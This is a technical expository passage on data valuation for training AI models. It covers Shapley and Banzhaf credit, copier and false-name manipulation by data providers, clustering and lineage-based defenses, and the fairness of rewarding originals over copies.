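Banzhaf values are robust to replication, but they generally don't add up to the total value of the documents. For ten copies of which one is enough, they add up to 10/512, so a developer who paid them out directly would distribute 2 percent of what the documents are worth together. If the model needed five of the ten, the values would add up to 2.46, and the developer would owe more than twice the total. Scaling the values to match a fixed fee brings back the reward for copying. After A adds a second copy, A has a Banzhaf value of 1/2 and B has 1/4, so A would again get 2/3 of the fee.

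Agarwal and colleagues prove that no rule can avoid this conflict when the items' owners are unknown. Without that information, a rule has to treat identical items equally. If it also pays out the full amount, two identical items get 1/2 each and three get 1/3 each. A seller who owns one of two identical items can therefore raise its pay from 1/2 to 2/3 by submitting a copy. Preventing this requires withholding some of the money or identifying who submitted each item.

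A value that is robust against sellers copying their own data can still reward people for copying someone else's. Suppose one publisher has the only page about Doss and would get a credit of 1. If another site copies the page, both the Shapley and Banzhaf values give each site 1/2. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) calls this a copier attack. Under the Shapley value, the copying site can get more by posting further copies. Under the Banzhaf value it can't get more than 1/2, but a second copy would cut the original publisher's credit to 1/4. The leave-one-out effect gives both the copying site and the original publisher a credit of 0.

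### How much do the scores depend on arbitrary choices?

After choosing a semivalue, an analyst must still define v for every possible training set. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, argue that several definitions are often equally reasonable but produce very different credit. A dishonest analyst could therefore try several and choose the one that favors a particular contributor.

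One such choice is how to handle very small training sets, from which a language model would learn almost nothing. An analyst might train a simpler model on them or treat them as worthless. One software package for data valuation ignores sets of fewer than five examples by default. In tests on several standard data sets, Diehl and Wilson counted the model as untrained when the training set was smaller than a cutoff, which they varied up to a tenth of the data. On a credit data set, changing the cutoff could change the median example's Shapley payout by about five times the average payout.

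This choice especially affects redundant documents. When one of the ten Doss documents is enough, whichever comes first in a random order gets the credit. With a cutoff at one tenth of a large corpus, v would stay at 0 until the set reached that size. The chance that at least one Doss document is in the first tenth is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent, and in those orders the document that completed the tenth would get the credit instead. The Doss documents would keep only about 35 percent of their Shapley credit. The rest would be spread thinly across the whole corpus, including the soup recipe, which would no longer be a null player. The Banzhaf values would barely change, because a set that includes each document with probability one half almost never contains less than a tenth of a large corpus. Diehl and Wilson likewise found that rankings by Banzhaf value were much more stable under this choice.

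Changing the scale of v can change the credit even if it preserves the order of the scores and so leads to the same choice of model. Suppose ten copies teach the answer to one question and a single document teaches the answer to another. If v is the number of correct answers, the single document gets half of the total Shapley credit. If v is the square of that number, it gets 70 percent, and if v is the square root, 33 percent. The single document usually arrives after at least one of the copies and so provides the second correct answer, which adds more to v when the number is squared. Symmetry still guarantees that the ten copies get equal credit, but it doesn't determine how much they get as a group.

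Diehl and Wilson found that the Banzhaf value was about as unstable as the Shapley value under changes of scale, and under changes in the relative cost of different errors. The leave-one-out effect keeps its ranking under any change of scale that preserves order, because every example's removal starts from the same full training set. (They also write that it lacks replication robustness and cite Han and colleagues, whose theorem proves the opposite.)

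The validation data used to measure performance can also shift the scores. *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (2026) studies how Shapley values change with noise in that data and with how well it covers cases near the boundary between two classes.

Two common accuracy measures can rank the same training examples in conflicting ways. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-Based Data Valuation*, ranked training examples by their contribution to plain accuracy and to the F1 score, which combines the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. On a credit data set, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.47 under the Shapley value, so examples that ranked high on one measure tended to rank low on the other. Under the Banzhaf value, the correlation was 0.87. The two rankings agreed more closely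 under the Banzhaf value than under the Shapley value on seven of the eight data sets, but on the eighth the correlation was 0.40 under Banzhaf and 0.67 under Shapley.

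## How can credit be kept from growing with the number of copies?

As the two-seller example showed, a developer who wants to remove the reward for copying has to withhold some of the money or find out which documents belong together.

Agarwal and colleagues withhold part of the payment for similar data by multiplying each item's Shapley value by e^(−s), where s is the item's total similarity to everything else on sale. If sellers A and B have identical data, each has a Shapley value of 1/2 and receives 1/2 · e^(−1), or 0.18. If A submits a second copy, each of the three items receives 1/3 · e^(−2), or 0.045, so A's total falls to 0.09. Copying therefore lowers A's payment, but it lowers B's even more, to 0.045. Even when nobody copies, the two sellers together receive only 37 percent of what their data are worth. Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek (2019), in *Collaborative Machine Learning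 Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments*, criticize this loss for honest sellers. Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson (2023), in *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets*, add that a spiteful seller could still use copies to hurt a competitor.

### Group first, then share

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, try to find out which documents belong together. They want to prevent false-name manipulation, in which one provider submits data under several accounts. Their method gives credit to clusters of matching documents and only then divides it among accounts:

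1. Compare the submitted documents and link those that match. The evidence can be identical hashes, embeddings whose similarity exceeds a threshold, or records of a common source.
2. Treat each connected set of linked documents as a cluster. Two documents that don't match each other still share a cluster if a chain of matches connects them.
3. Replace each cluster with a representative, such as a single copy.
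4. Train models on the representatives of different sets of clusters, and compute each cluster's Shapley value (or another semivalue) from the results.
5. Divide each cluster's credit among the accounts that submitted its documents.

Without step 3, ten copies in a cluster would still influence the model more than one would, and so change v. If the developer later trains the final model on all the raw submissions, the copies regain that influence but still don't earn more.

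Step 5 can undo the earlier steps if it splits a cluster's credit equally among accounts. Suppose A and B submit the same page, and the two copies form one cluster with a credit of 1. A and B then get 1/2 each. But if A opens a second account and submits the page again, A gets 2/3, as it would without clustering. An equal share per account is safe only when all the accounts in a cluster belong to the same provider.

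Counting the raw documents from each account would reward copies too. Burnat and Davidson prefer to count only the distinct documents left after step 3. That requires a fixed rule for who owns a page that several accounts submitted, and the result must not depend on the number of copies. Credit could also be divided by true owner, which requires reliable ownership records.

A provider provably gains nothing from a manipulation if it leaves the clusters and their representatives unchanged and the provider's accounts together keep the same share of every cluster. This is because a payment is a share multiplied by a cluster's credit, and neither changes. The proof works for any semivalue.

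If the conditions hold only approximately, the size of four kinds of error limits how much a provider can gain. The provider's accounts may get a larger share of a cluster, some copies may fall outside the original clusters and form their own, the credit of the original clusters may change, and the estimates of that credit may be wrong.

### Splitting a data set instead of copying it

A provider can also raise its Shapley credit without making copies, by splitting its data between accounts. Suppose a model needs the data of both A and B, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If A splits its data between two accounts and the model needs both halves as well as B's data, each of the three accounts gets 1/3, so A gets 2/3 in total. Copying would give A the same gain if A's and B's data were redundant rather than complementary.

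From this example, Burnat and Davidson conclude that no mechanism can pay every account its exact Shapley value and also prevent providers from gaining through extra accounts. Requiring exact Shapley values already fixes every payment, so the example only has to show that providers can increase their total Shapley value by splitting into several accounts. The result does not rule out other payment rules.

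The gain can be large. If the model needs the data of n providers and one of them splits its data among k accounts, all of them indispensable, that provider's credit grows by a factor of

nk/(n + k − 1)

With eight providers and three accounts, the factor is 2.4. Under the Banzhaf value, it is k/2ᵏ⁻¹, which is 1 for two accounts and 0.75 for three, so splitting never increases a provider's total credit in this case.

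A fee per account would also discourage splitting. With two providers, A's second account adds 1/6 of the total value to A's credit, a third account adds 1/12, and a fourth adds 1/20. If each extra account cost a tenth of the total value, A would stop at two accounts.

### Tests with simulated providers

Burnat and Davidson simulated eight providers with 60 examples each and credited them for the accuracy of a logistic regression model. They ran every test with 50 random seeds. The table gives the manipulating provider's total credit divided by its credit for honest reporting, so 1 means no gain.

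| Manipulation | Shapley value of each account | Clusters based on similarity | Clusters based on true ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies in extra accounts | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Near-copies in extra accounts | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Three accounts, no copies | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.00 |

Copying raised credit by 74 percent without clustering, but with clustering it lowered credit slightly, to 0.96 times its original value. The researchers attribute this loss to estimation noise, although it is about four times the standard error. Clustering examples by their recorded source worked as well as clustering them by similarity.

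Neither kind of evidence helped when a provider simply split different examples among three accounts. There was nothing to match, and the provider still gained 61 percent. Only knowing who owned the accounts removed the gain. In practice, that would mean checking identities, linking accounts by their behavior, or tracing licenses.

Simpler rules had mixed results. A flat fee per example gave no reward for splitting, but copying raised the provider's payment by 77 percent. Banzhaf values without clustering reduced the copier's credit to 0.70 and the splitter's to 0.93, but they generally don't add up to a fixed fee.

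### Choosing the similarity threshold

In these simulations, a cosine similarity of 0.90 or more was a good threshold for detecting near-copies. Lowering it to 0.85 raised the copier's gain to 25 percent. With the plain split, the copier gained 84 percent at a threshold of 0.85, more than the 60 percent it gained under ordinary Shapley values with no defense.

A low threshold harms honest providers by linking them to the manipulator. Suppose A and B have unrelated data worth 1 each, and A has spread its data over three accounts. If false matches put all four accounts in one cluster, the cluster is worth 2. Splitting this value equally among the accounts gives A 1.5 and B only 0.5.

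To measure this effect, Burnat and Davidson started from the true clusters and added errors at random. When they removed 40 percent of the correct links, the credit of a provider with near-copies rose 13 percent. When they instead linked unrelated items from different providers at a rate of 40 percent, that provider's credit rose to 2.46 times the honest level. Ordinary Shapley values gave 1.71 times in the same test, and clustering was already worse than that at a false-link rate of 20 percent.

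The rule for dividing a cluster makes a big difference here. In a second run with a false-link rate of 20 percent, the copier got 1.80 times its honest credit when each account received an equal share, and 1.38 times when shares were based on the number of distinct documents. Distinct documents were easy to count because each account in the simulation had only one true owner.

The researchers then repeated the tests with real images and news texts, using four providers with 50 examples each. Near-copies raised a provider's Shapley credit by 72 percent for the texts but only 7 percent for the images. Each image provider held a single class of images, while the news texts were distributed at random, so the images were more complementary. This probably explains the difference, since copying raises credit when returns diminish. Clustering by true ownership removed the gain in both cases.

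Without ownership data, no single threshold worked for both images and text. For images, thresholds of 0.90 and above removed the gain. For text, 0.90 and below worked, but at 0.95 and above the copier still got 1.78 times its honest credit. The results differ because the near-copies were made by adding random noise to embeddings of different scales. The same noise barely changes the direction of an image vector of length 28 but noticeably changes that of a text vector of length 1. The typical similarity between an original and its near-copy was above 0.99 for images and about 0.92 for text. Because the near-copies were noisy vectors instead of rewritten articles, these results are also weak evidence about real paraphrases.

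Burnat and Davidson propose estimating a usable range of similarity thresholds before paying anyone. The upper end is the similarity that most near-copies still reach. The lower end is the threshold at which chains of matches, in a simulation, stop linking different providers. For IMDB film reviews, which they used to tune the method, the estimated range was 0.78 to 0.92, and thresholds from 0.78 to 0.90 worked. For STL-10, an image collection not used for tuning, the estimated range also began at 0.78. The copier gained 70 percent at 0.75, just below that range, and nothing at 0.80.

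The STL-10 test supports the prediction about false links, but it isn't evidence that clustering stops copiers. Ordinary Shapley values gave the copier no gain on that dataset either, so clustering could only do harm.

The method also might not work for a large corpus. When most documents are unique, there are almost as many clusters as documents, and estimating their Shapley values requires training a model on many sets of clusters. One run with eight text providers and 100 examples each took over two hours, even though the model was only a logistic regression on precomputed embeddings.

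### Value functions that ignore copies

Another idea is to define v so that copies don't change it. *LAVA* (2023) values a training set by its statistical distance from a validation set. Repeating the whole training set five times leaves this distance unchanged, and repeating a single point many times increases it.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Validation Free and Replication Robust Volume-based Data Valuation*, use no validation set and measure how diverse the data are. If X is the table of examples and their features, its volume is

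√det(XᵀX)

The volume is large when examples point in many different directions, but copies also increase it. With one feature and n examples that all equal 1, the volume is √n, so going from one example to ten identical ones raises it from 1 to 3.16.

Their "robust volume" therefore divides the space of possible examples into small cubes and replaces all the points in a cube with their average. It then multiplies the volume by a factor for every occupied cube,

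1 + α + α² + … + α^c

where c is the number of points in the cube and α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1, the value of the repeated example is 1.10 for one copy and 1.11 for ten. Setting α to 0 removes the reward entirely, but also discards the information about how common each kind of example is. In tests with up to 100 copies, a copier's share grew quickly under the plain volume and stayed nearly constant under the robust one.

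Choosing the width of the cubes raises the same problem as choosing a similarity threshold, because wide cubes catch noisy copies but also merge different examples. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their correction can undervalue an honest data set that happens to contain similar points. Volume also ignores labels. *OpenDataVal* (2023), a benchmark for data valuation, gives this as a reason that volume performs poorly on many tasks. Two biographies of Doss that differ only in the name of the town would count as near-copies, although one teaches the model the wrong answer.

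Even if the value function v ignores copies, a seller can raise its total Shapley value by entering copies under false names. In the two-seller example, v already ignores copies, but A still gains because its extra copy counts as a new player. Ignoring copies in v therefore keeps A's credit from growing only if A holds all its copies in one account.

### Making every account pay to enter

Ohrimenko and colleagues treat copies as new players but charge each one. In their market, every participant supplies training data and buys a better model for its own task. Participants pay for the improvement over what they could achieve with their own data alone, and the market divides this money among them using Shapley values. The value function adds the accuracy of the joint model to the improvement each participant gets from it.

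Suppose A and B can each reach 50 percent accuracy alone and 100 percent together, and a 50-point improvement costs $0.50. Each pays $0.50 and gets $0.50 back. If A enters a second time with a copy of its data, its two accounts pay $1.00 but receive only $0.70, so A loses $0.30 by copying. The market works without a similarity measure and pays out everything it collects.

The proof that participants never gain by copying their data assumes that copies leave the trained model unchanged. In a test with handwritten digits, adding up to 50 copies of one participant's 1,000 images lowered overall accuracy only slightly. The proof also assumes that data become more valuable as other participants join, whereas redundant data become less valuable. Ohrimenko and colleagues note that this second assumption is sufficient but not necessary.

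The requirement that every seller also be a buyer is a bigger obstacle for web text, and Falconer and colleagues consider it impractical. The ten publishers of the Doss documents have no prediction task to submit, and a developer can't charge them for improving a model they never asked for.

### Adding up credit document by document

Similarity checks still can't detect a provider who splits data across several accounts without copying any of it. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, call this a shell company attack. It works when a market treats each account's data as a single player. They propose computing a Shapley value for each data point and paying each provider the sum of their points' values. Moving points between accounts then has no effect on the provider's total. They prove that this is the only rule that satisfies group versions of Shapley's axioms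 and also keeps a group's credit the same however others divide up their data.

In the earlier example where A's two halves and B's data are all necessary, suppose each half is one document. A gets 2/3 whether it uses one account or two. The rule removes A's incentive to split its data between accounts, because A already gets the higher amount with one.

To test the rule, the researchers fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on 30 logo images from each of four brands, then split the Google and Sprite images into two accounts per brand. When the market treated accounts as players, the split raised both brands' shares. Each received more credit than Vodafone even for images generated from the prompt "A logo by Vodafone". Under the new rule, the split barely changed the shares.

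But the rule doesn't protect against copying, since each copy is another data point with its own Shapley value. Lee and colleagues suggest removing duplicates beforehand, and consider it an open problem in general to protect against both copying and splitting. Burnat and Davidson suggest combining the two methods by first clustering the documents and then adding up the clusters' Shapley values for each owner. Clusters with several owners would still need a rule for dividing the credit. The method also takes a lot of computation, since even Lee and colleagues' faster algorithm needs a number of training runs roughly proportional to the number of data points.

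None of these designs covers every way to change a payment. Providers can alter their data instead of copying it. In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (2024), an attack that exploits the high scores of unusual examples raised compensation by 185 to 643 percent.

Developers can manipulate payments too. In *FU-AUTHOR*, Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on 20 books and divided each dollar among the 1,000 text passages that TRAK ranked highest. They then trained the model further on the books whose authors were due payment, while making it partly unlearn the free books. The authors' share fell from 72 cents to 26, although an AI judge recognized the source of the generated text more often than before. Training harder on a text shrinks its gradients, much as confident predictions hid the supporting documents in CATT. The manipulation also reduced the model's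 accuracy at predicting unseen text from the authors' books from 68 to 48 percent.

### Independent authors who agree

One objection to grouping similar documents is that it treats independent authors as copiers. Ten people might each have interviewed Doss and written down her birthplace. Burnat and Davidson agree that it's impossible to tell from the documents alone whether authors worked independently, because two identical submissions could come from two people or from one person with two accounts. They reply that a rule can still divide the cluster's credit equally in both cases. That is fair to two independent authors, but it gives a person with two accounts a double share.

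How much independent authors lose through grouping depends on v. If one document is enough to teach the fact, they lose nothing, because each of the ten gets 1/10 with or without grouping.

In the original Doss example, each author gets 0.093 without grouping but only 0.068, about 27 percent less, if a single document represents the cluster. A second document adds 0.20 to the 0.68 from the first, so the developer could reduce this loss by keeping two documents as the representative, which would give each author 0.088. If a short note represented a biography that also contains Doss's birth year, the biography would lose its credit for the year. For such cases, Burnat and Davidson suggest keeping all the documents but limiting the cluster's total weight in training.

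Incomplete grouping can be much more unfair. Suppose one document is enough, and the similarity measure links nine of the ten but misses the French encyclopedia entry. There are now two clusters with a Shapley value of 1/2 each, so the encyclopedia gets 1/2 and the other nine authors get 1/18 each, because their wording was more alike. A copier who paraphrases well enough to avoid being grouped with the others would get the same 1/2.

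A developer can protect independent authors by linking only pages that share long passages word for word, since people writing separately rarely produce such matches. Ten independently written pages about Doss's birthplace would then remain ten clusters and earn 1/10 each. But a single publisher could post ten paraphrases under ten accounts, and these would also count as ten clusters, so the publisher would collect the entire payment.

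## Should the original earn more than its copies?

Clustering usually splits the credit equally between an author and someone who copied the author's page. Whether this is fair depends on whether one accepts the symmetry axiom, which gives exact copies equal credit.

Diehl and Wilson accept a version of symmetry because learning algorithms often assume that the order of the examples carries no information. Two identical pages affect training in the same way, whoever wrote the text first. Zheng, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley*, object that a company could copy someone else's data set, train on both versions and collect half the Shapley credit. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* likewise holds that all the credit should go to the originator. Measuring v more carefully can't settle the dispute, because v is the same for a page and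 its exact copy. The two sides disagree about whether credit should reflect only a document's effect on the model or also where its information came from.

Chen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Time-Aware Fairness in Data Sharing*, give a different reason to pay some contributors more. Those who join a project early risk getting a late reward or none, and they encourage others to join. The researchers therefore require equal pay for equal data only when two contributors join at the same time. But under this rule, a copier who joins early could earn more than an author who joins late.

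### Putting the original first

An order-restricted Shapley value averages marginal contributions only over orders in which each source comes before its derivatives. Computing it requires the data's lineage, a record of which documents derive from which.

Suppose a training set contains an original and two copies, and the model needs only one of them. The three documents can arrive in six orders, and whichever comes first gets a credit of 1. Each comes first in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. If the original must precede its copies, only two orders remain. The original comes first in both, so it gets 1 and the copies get 0.

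The result depends on how v grows with the number of documents:

| v with one, two and three documents | Shapley value of each | Original, if it must come first | Each copy, if the original comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 (one is enough) | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 (ridge regression) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| 0, 1, 1 (two are needed) | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 |

In the ridge example, the copies get some credit because repetition improves the prediction. In the last row, the original gets none, because the model learns nothing from one document alone and the document that completes the pair is always a copy. Coming first therefore helps the original only when the returns to repetition diminish.

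Other rules based on timing treat that last case differently. Suppose there is only one copy, so the model needs both documents. *Fair Incentives for Early Arrival in 0-1 Cooperative Games* (2025) describes a method that gives the whole reward to the first participant who is indispensable, which here is the original if it arrives first. Averaged over all arrival orders, each participant's reward equals their Shapley value. Chen and colleagues instead require equal rewards for two contributors who are both necessary, regardless of when they joined.

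### Ordered groups and lineage links

Asymmetric Data Shapley, the method that Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2024, sorts the data into ordered groups, such as originals first and derivatives second. It averages over all orders within each group but never lets a later group come before an earlier one. The credits in group k therefore add up to

v(groups 1 to k) − v(groups 1 to k − 1)

The originals get exactly what they would get if no derivatives existed, and the derivatives share whatever they add.

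Two groups can be too coarse if some derivatives have derivatives of their own, so *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses links between individual documents. Its method builds on Faigle and Kern's precedence Shapley value (1992), which gives equal weight to every order that respects the links.

The two approaches differ when a publisher copies its own page. Suppose A and B have written identical pages independently, and A posts a second copy. With ordered groups, both originals come before the copy, so A and B get 1/2 each. With links, A's original must precede A's copy, but B's page can come anywhere. That leaves three orders, and A's original comes first in two of them. A therefore gets 2/3 and B gets 1/3, the same totals as under the ordinary Shapley value, except that the links move the credit for A's copy to A's original.

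### Experiments with copied data

Zheng and colleagues tested their method on 500 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. They trained a classifier that labels an image by a vote of its five nearest neighbors, then added one and later two full copies of the data. Under the ordinary Shapley value, each copy lowered the creators' credit and raised the copier's. With ordered groups, the creators' credit stayed constant. The copies still earned a little, because duplicates take up places among the five neighbors and slightly change the votes.

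*Rethinking Data Value* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 100 simulated data markets. The originals' Shapley credit fell to a half after one full copy and to a third after two, while ordered groups gave the copies no credit. The ordinary Shapley value could also give useful derived data too little credit. Extra examples of an underrepresented class improved the classifier, but the Shapley value assigned most of the gain to the originals and almost none to the extra examples. Ordered groups credited the extra examples with the improvement.

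The same researchers also built a market from MNIST in which two contributors supplied overlapping images, a service removed the duplicates, and a fourth party added a copy of the cleaned data. The useless copy got about 0.14 out of a total credit of 0.38 under the Shapley value, and nothing with ordered groups. The Shapley value also gave the deduplication service almost nothing, although its work had improved the model.

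Lee and colleagues used a more complicated lineage with eight providers of 100 images each. The Owner had original images, and the Anchor had rotated, blurred or otherwise altered versions of them. Four other providers generated synthetic images with models trained on the Owner's or the Anchor's data. The Copier took half of its images from the Owner and half from the Anchor, and the Poisoner did the same but gave them wrong labels. The table shows some of the MNIST results, measured in test accuracy.

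| Provider | Shapley value | Two ordered groups | Full lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 0.096 | 0.527 | 0.527 |
| Anchor | 0.115 | 0.047 | 0.093 |
| Copier | 0.085 | 0.007 | −0.003 |
| Poisoner | 0.018 | −0.018 | −0.014 |

Under the ordinary Shapley value, the Owner earned less than the Anchor and all four providers of synthetic images. With the full lineage, the Owner's share of the total rose from 12 to 65 percent. The Copier received slightly more credit with two groups than with the full lineage because it shared a group with the Anchor, so its copies could come before the images it had copied. On CIFAR-10, the full lineage raised the Owner's credit from 0.094 to 0.508 and lowered the Copier's from 0.074 to −0.005.

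These numbers show how much the choice of rule matters, but they are weak evidence that the new division is fairer. The assumed lineage, in which every other provider's data derived from the Owner's, guaranteed that the Owner always came first and received the full value of its images alone.

A better test is whether the credit helps someone choose data. Zheng and colleagues ranked derived examples for an organization that already had the originals. Adding the top-ranked examples generally improved accuracy more when the ranking used ordered groups than when it used ordinary Shapley values or leave-one-out effects. This is expected, since ordered groups measure what an example adds to data the organization already has. The result supports using the method to decide which data to buy, but it doesn't show what an author deserves.

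### Weights and uncertain lineage

Lee and colleagues' method also gives each contributor a weight, which affects the order wherever the links leave it open. A contributor with a larger weight is likely to come later, when more of the other documents are already present, and this usually lowers the credit for redundant data. The researchers suggest larger weights for contributors who are less trusted or carry more legal risk.

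Weights can reduce A's gain from copying its own page. If A's copy has weight b and the two originals have weight 1, A's total is

(1 + b)/(1 + 2b)

A gets 2/3 when b = 1 and 0.53 when b = 9, and its total approaches 1/2 as b grows further. Because someone has to choose b, Lee and colleagues recommend a "priority sweep", which varies one contributor's weight while holding everything else fixed. If the credit hardly changes, the choice of weight doesn't matter much.

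Links are all or nothing, while evidence about who copied whom is often partial. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* therefore makes orders that violate a link less likely instead of forbidding them. Without individual weights, the probability of an order is proportional to

exp(−β · total strength of the links it violates)

where β sets how much the links count overall. Suppose one page is enough and a link of strength 1 says that A's page came before B's. A then gets 1/(1 + e^(−β)), which is 0.50 for β = 0, 0.73 for β = 1 and 0.95 for β = 3.

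This version also allows circular links. If the evidence is equally strong that A copied B, that B copied C and that C copied A, each gets 1/3.

The paper tests the method on 20 language models that answer questions together, using people's preferences between pairs of models as links. GPT-4's credit was 1.26 without links and 6.85 with very strong ones. When the researchers also gave strong priority to open-source models, GPT-4's credit fell to 1.05. They treat β as an expression of the evaluator's preferences, which the data can't determine, so a developer could choose a setting that favors a particular publisher.

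Zheng and colleagues propose using probabilities directly as shares of credit. If there is a 70 percent chance that A wrote the page and B copied it, and a 30 percent chance of the reverse, A gets 0.7 and B gets 0.3. If the evidence only puts A's chance between 40 and 80 percent, they report a range of 0.4 to 0.8 for A's credit. The range shows the uncertainty more clearly than a choice of β does, though a payment still requires a single number.

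### Does an unused source deserve credit?

If a deduplication tool keeps one of ten identical pages, the nine deleted pages are idle backups that would have served equally well.

*It Pays to Brag?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) studies this question for intellectual work in general. Euler derived the sum of 1/n² in 1735 using Newton's identities, and a later proof uses the Pythagorean theorem. Should credit for Euler's result go only to Newton, whose work he used, or also to Pythagoras, whose theorem allows another proof?

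In their model, a creator chooses one of several ways to produce a result. The value v(S, x) is what the contributors in S achieve when the creator chooses route x. Credit can't be negative, and a rule may satisfy these conditions:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to the value of the chosen route.
- Submodularity: overlapping contributions don't earn extra credit when considered together. For any two value functions v and w, each person's credit under max(v, w) plus their credit under min(v, w) is at most their credit under v plus their credit under w. This is weaker than the Shapley value's linearity axiom.
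- Nullity: someone who adds nothing on any route gets nothing.

Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that under any rule with the first two properties, credit can't depend on the routes the creator didn't choose. The proof splits v into a part for the chosen route and a part for all the others. The second part has zero value on the chosen route, so by efficiency nobody gets credit for it. By submodularity, nobody can get more credit from v than from the first part alone. Both sets of credits add up to the same total, so nobody can get less either.

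If the ten identical pages are ten possible routes, a rule with all three properties gives all the credit to whichever page the tool kept. Order-restricted Shapley values do the same, so the original's author gets nothing if the tool deletes the original and keeps a copy.

Such rules can also reward a creator for a bad choice. Suppose the creator can work alone and produce something worth 0.01, or use someone else's work, add nothing to it, and get a result worth 1. The three conditions give the creator 0.01 for the first option and 0 for the second, so the creator does best by choosing the result worth a hundredth as much. The theorem shows that no rule with all three properties can always make the most valuable option the best one for the creator.

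Giving up submodularity removes the conflict. One rule divides the value of the chosen route equally among everyone who could have contributed to at least one route. In this example the creator gets half of either result, so prefers the one worth 1. The ten publishers would get 1/10 each, whichever page the tool kept. But this rule gives a trivial contributor as much as an essential one, and it rewards copying. A publisher who submitted an eleventh copy under another name would get 2/11.

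The theorem takes v as fixed, and Doron-Arad and Mossel note that it does not rule out using alternatives to define v. A developer could define v on the corpus before deduplication, or treat all ten pages as one cluster and divide the cluster's credit. Either choice would let the deleted pages receive some credit while still meeting the theorem's conditions.

### When the origin is unknown

Lee and colleagues stress that the lineage is the analyst's assumption. If two people claim the same discovery, Lee and colleagues expect the credit to differ greatly depending on who came first or whether the two worked independently. In a separate test, they divided a classifier's performance among the features of census data, such as age and education. Most changes to a single link in the assumed lineage shifted the credit by less than 5 percent. But when two pages are identical and one is enough, changing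 a single link can move all the credit from one publisher to the other.

Copiers have a reason to hide their copying. If nobody can prove that B copied A's page, B gets 1/2 instead of 0. Text matching can show that two pages share a passage, but not which publisher wrote it. The date a crawler found a page doesn't settle this either, because the crawler may have found the copy first.

Some groups have no original. If ten authors interviewed Doss separately, none of their pages was copied from another, so an order-restricted rule gives the same credit as the ordinary Shapley value. In other groups, the original exists but isn't in the training data, so the rule can't credit its author. If the first article about Doss is behind a paywall and the corpus contains only two copies, the copiers get 1/2 each and the author gets nothing.

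Contributors can also be ordered by date when nobody copied anything. In one experiment by Zheng and colleagues (2024), three contributors supplied traffic records from July, August and September. July's credit fell under the ordinary Shapley value as the later records arrived, but stayed constant when the contributors were placed in ordered groups. The August records were new observations, so the argument against copiers is no reason to put July first.

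The order of training may also differ from the order of authorship. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a developer trains on the same data in two stages, with a different contributor supplying it each time. The first stage adds 5 units of value and the second adds 1, and their method pays the contributors accordingly. If the first contributor had copied the data from the second, the copier would get 5 and the author 1. To put the author first, the developer would need to know what the model would have learned from the original in the first stage, which could take another training run.
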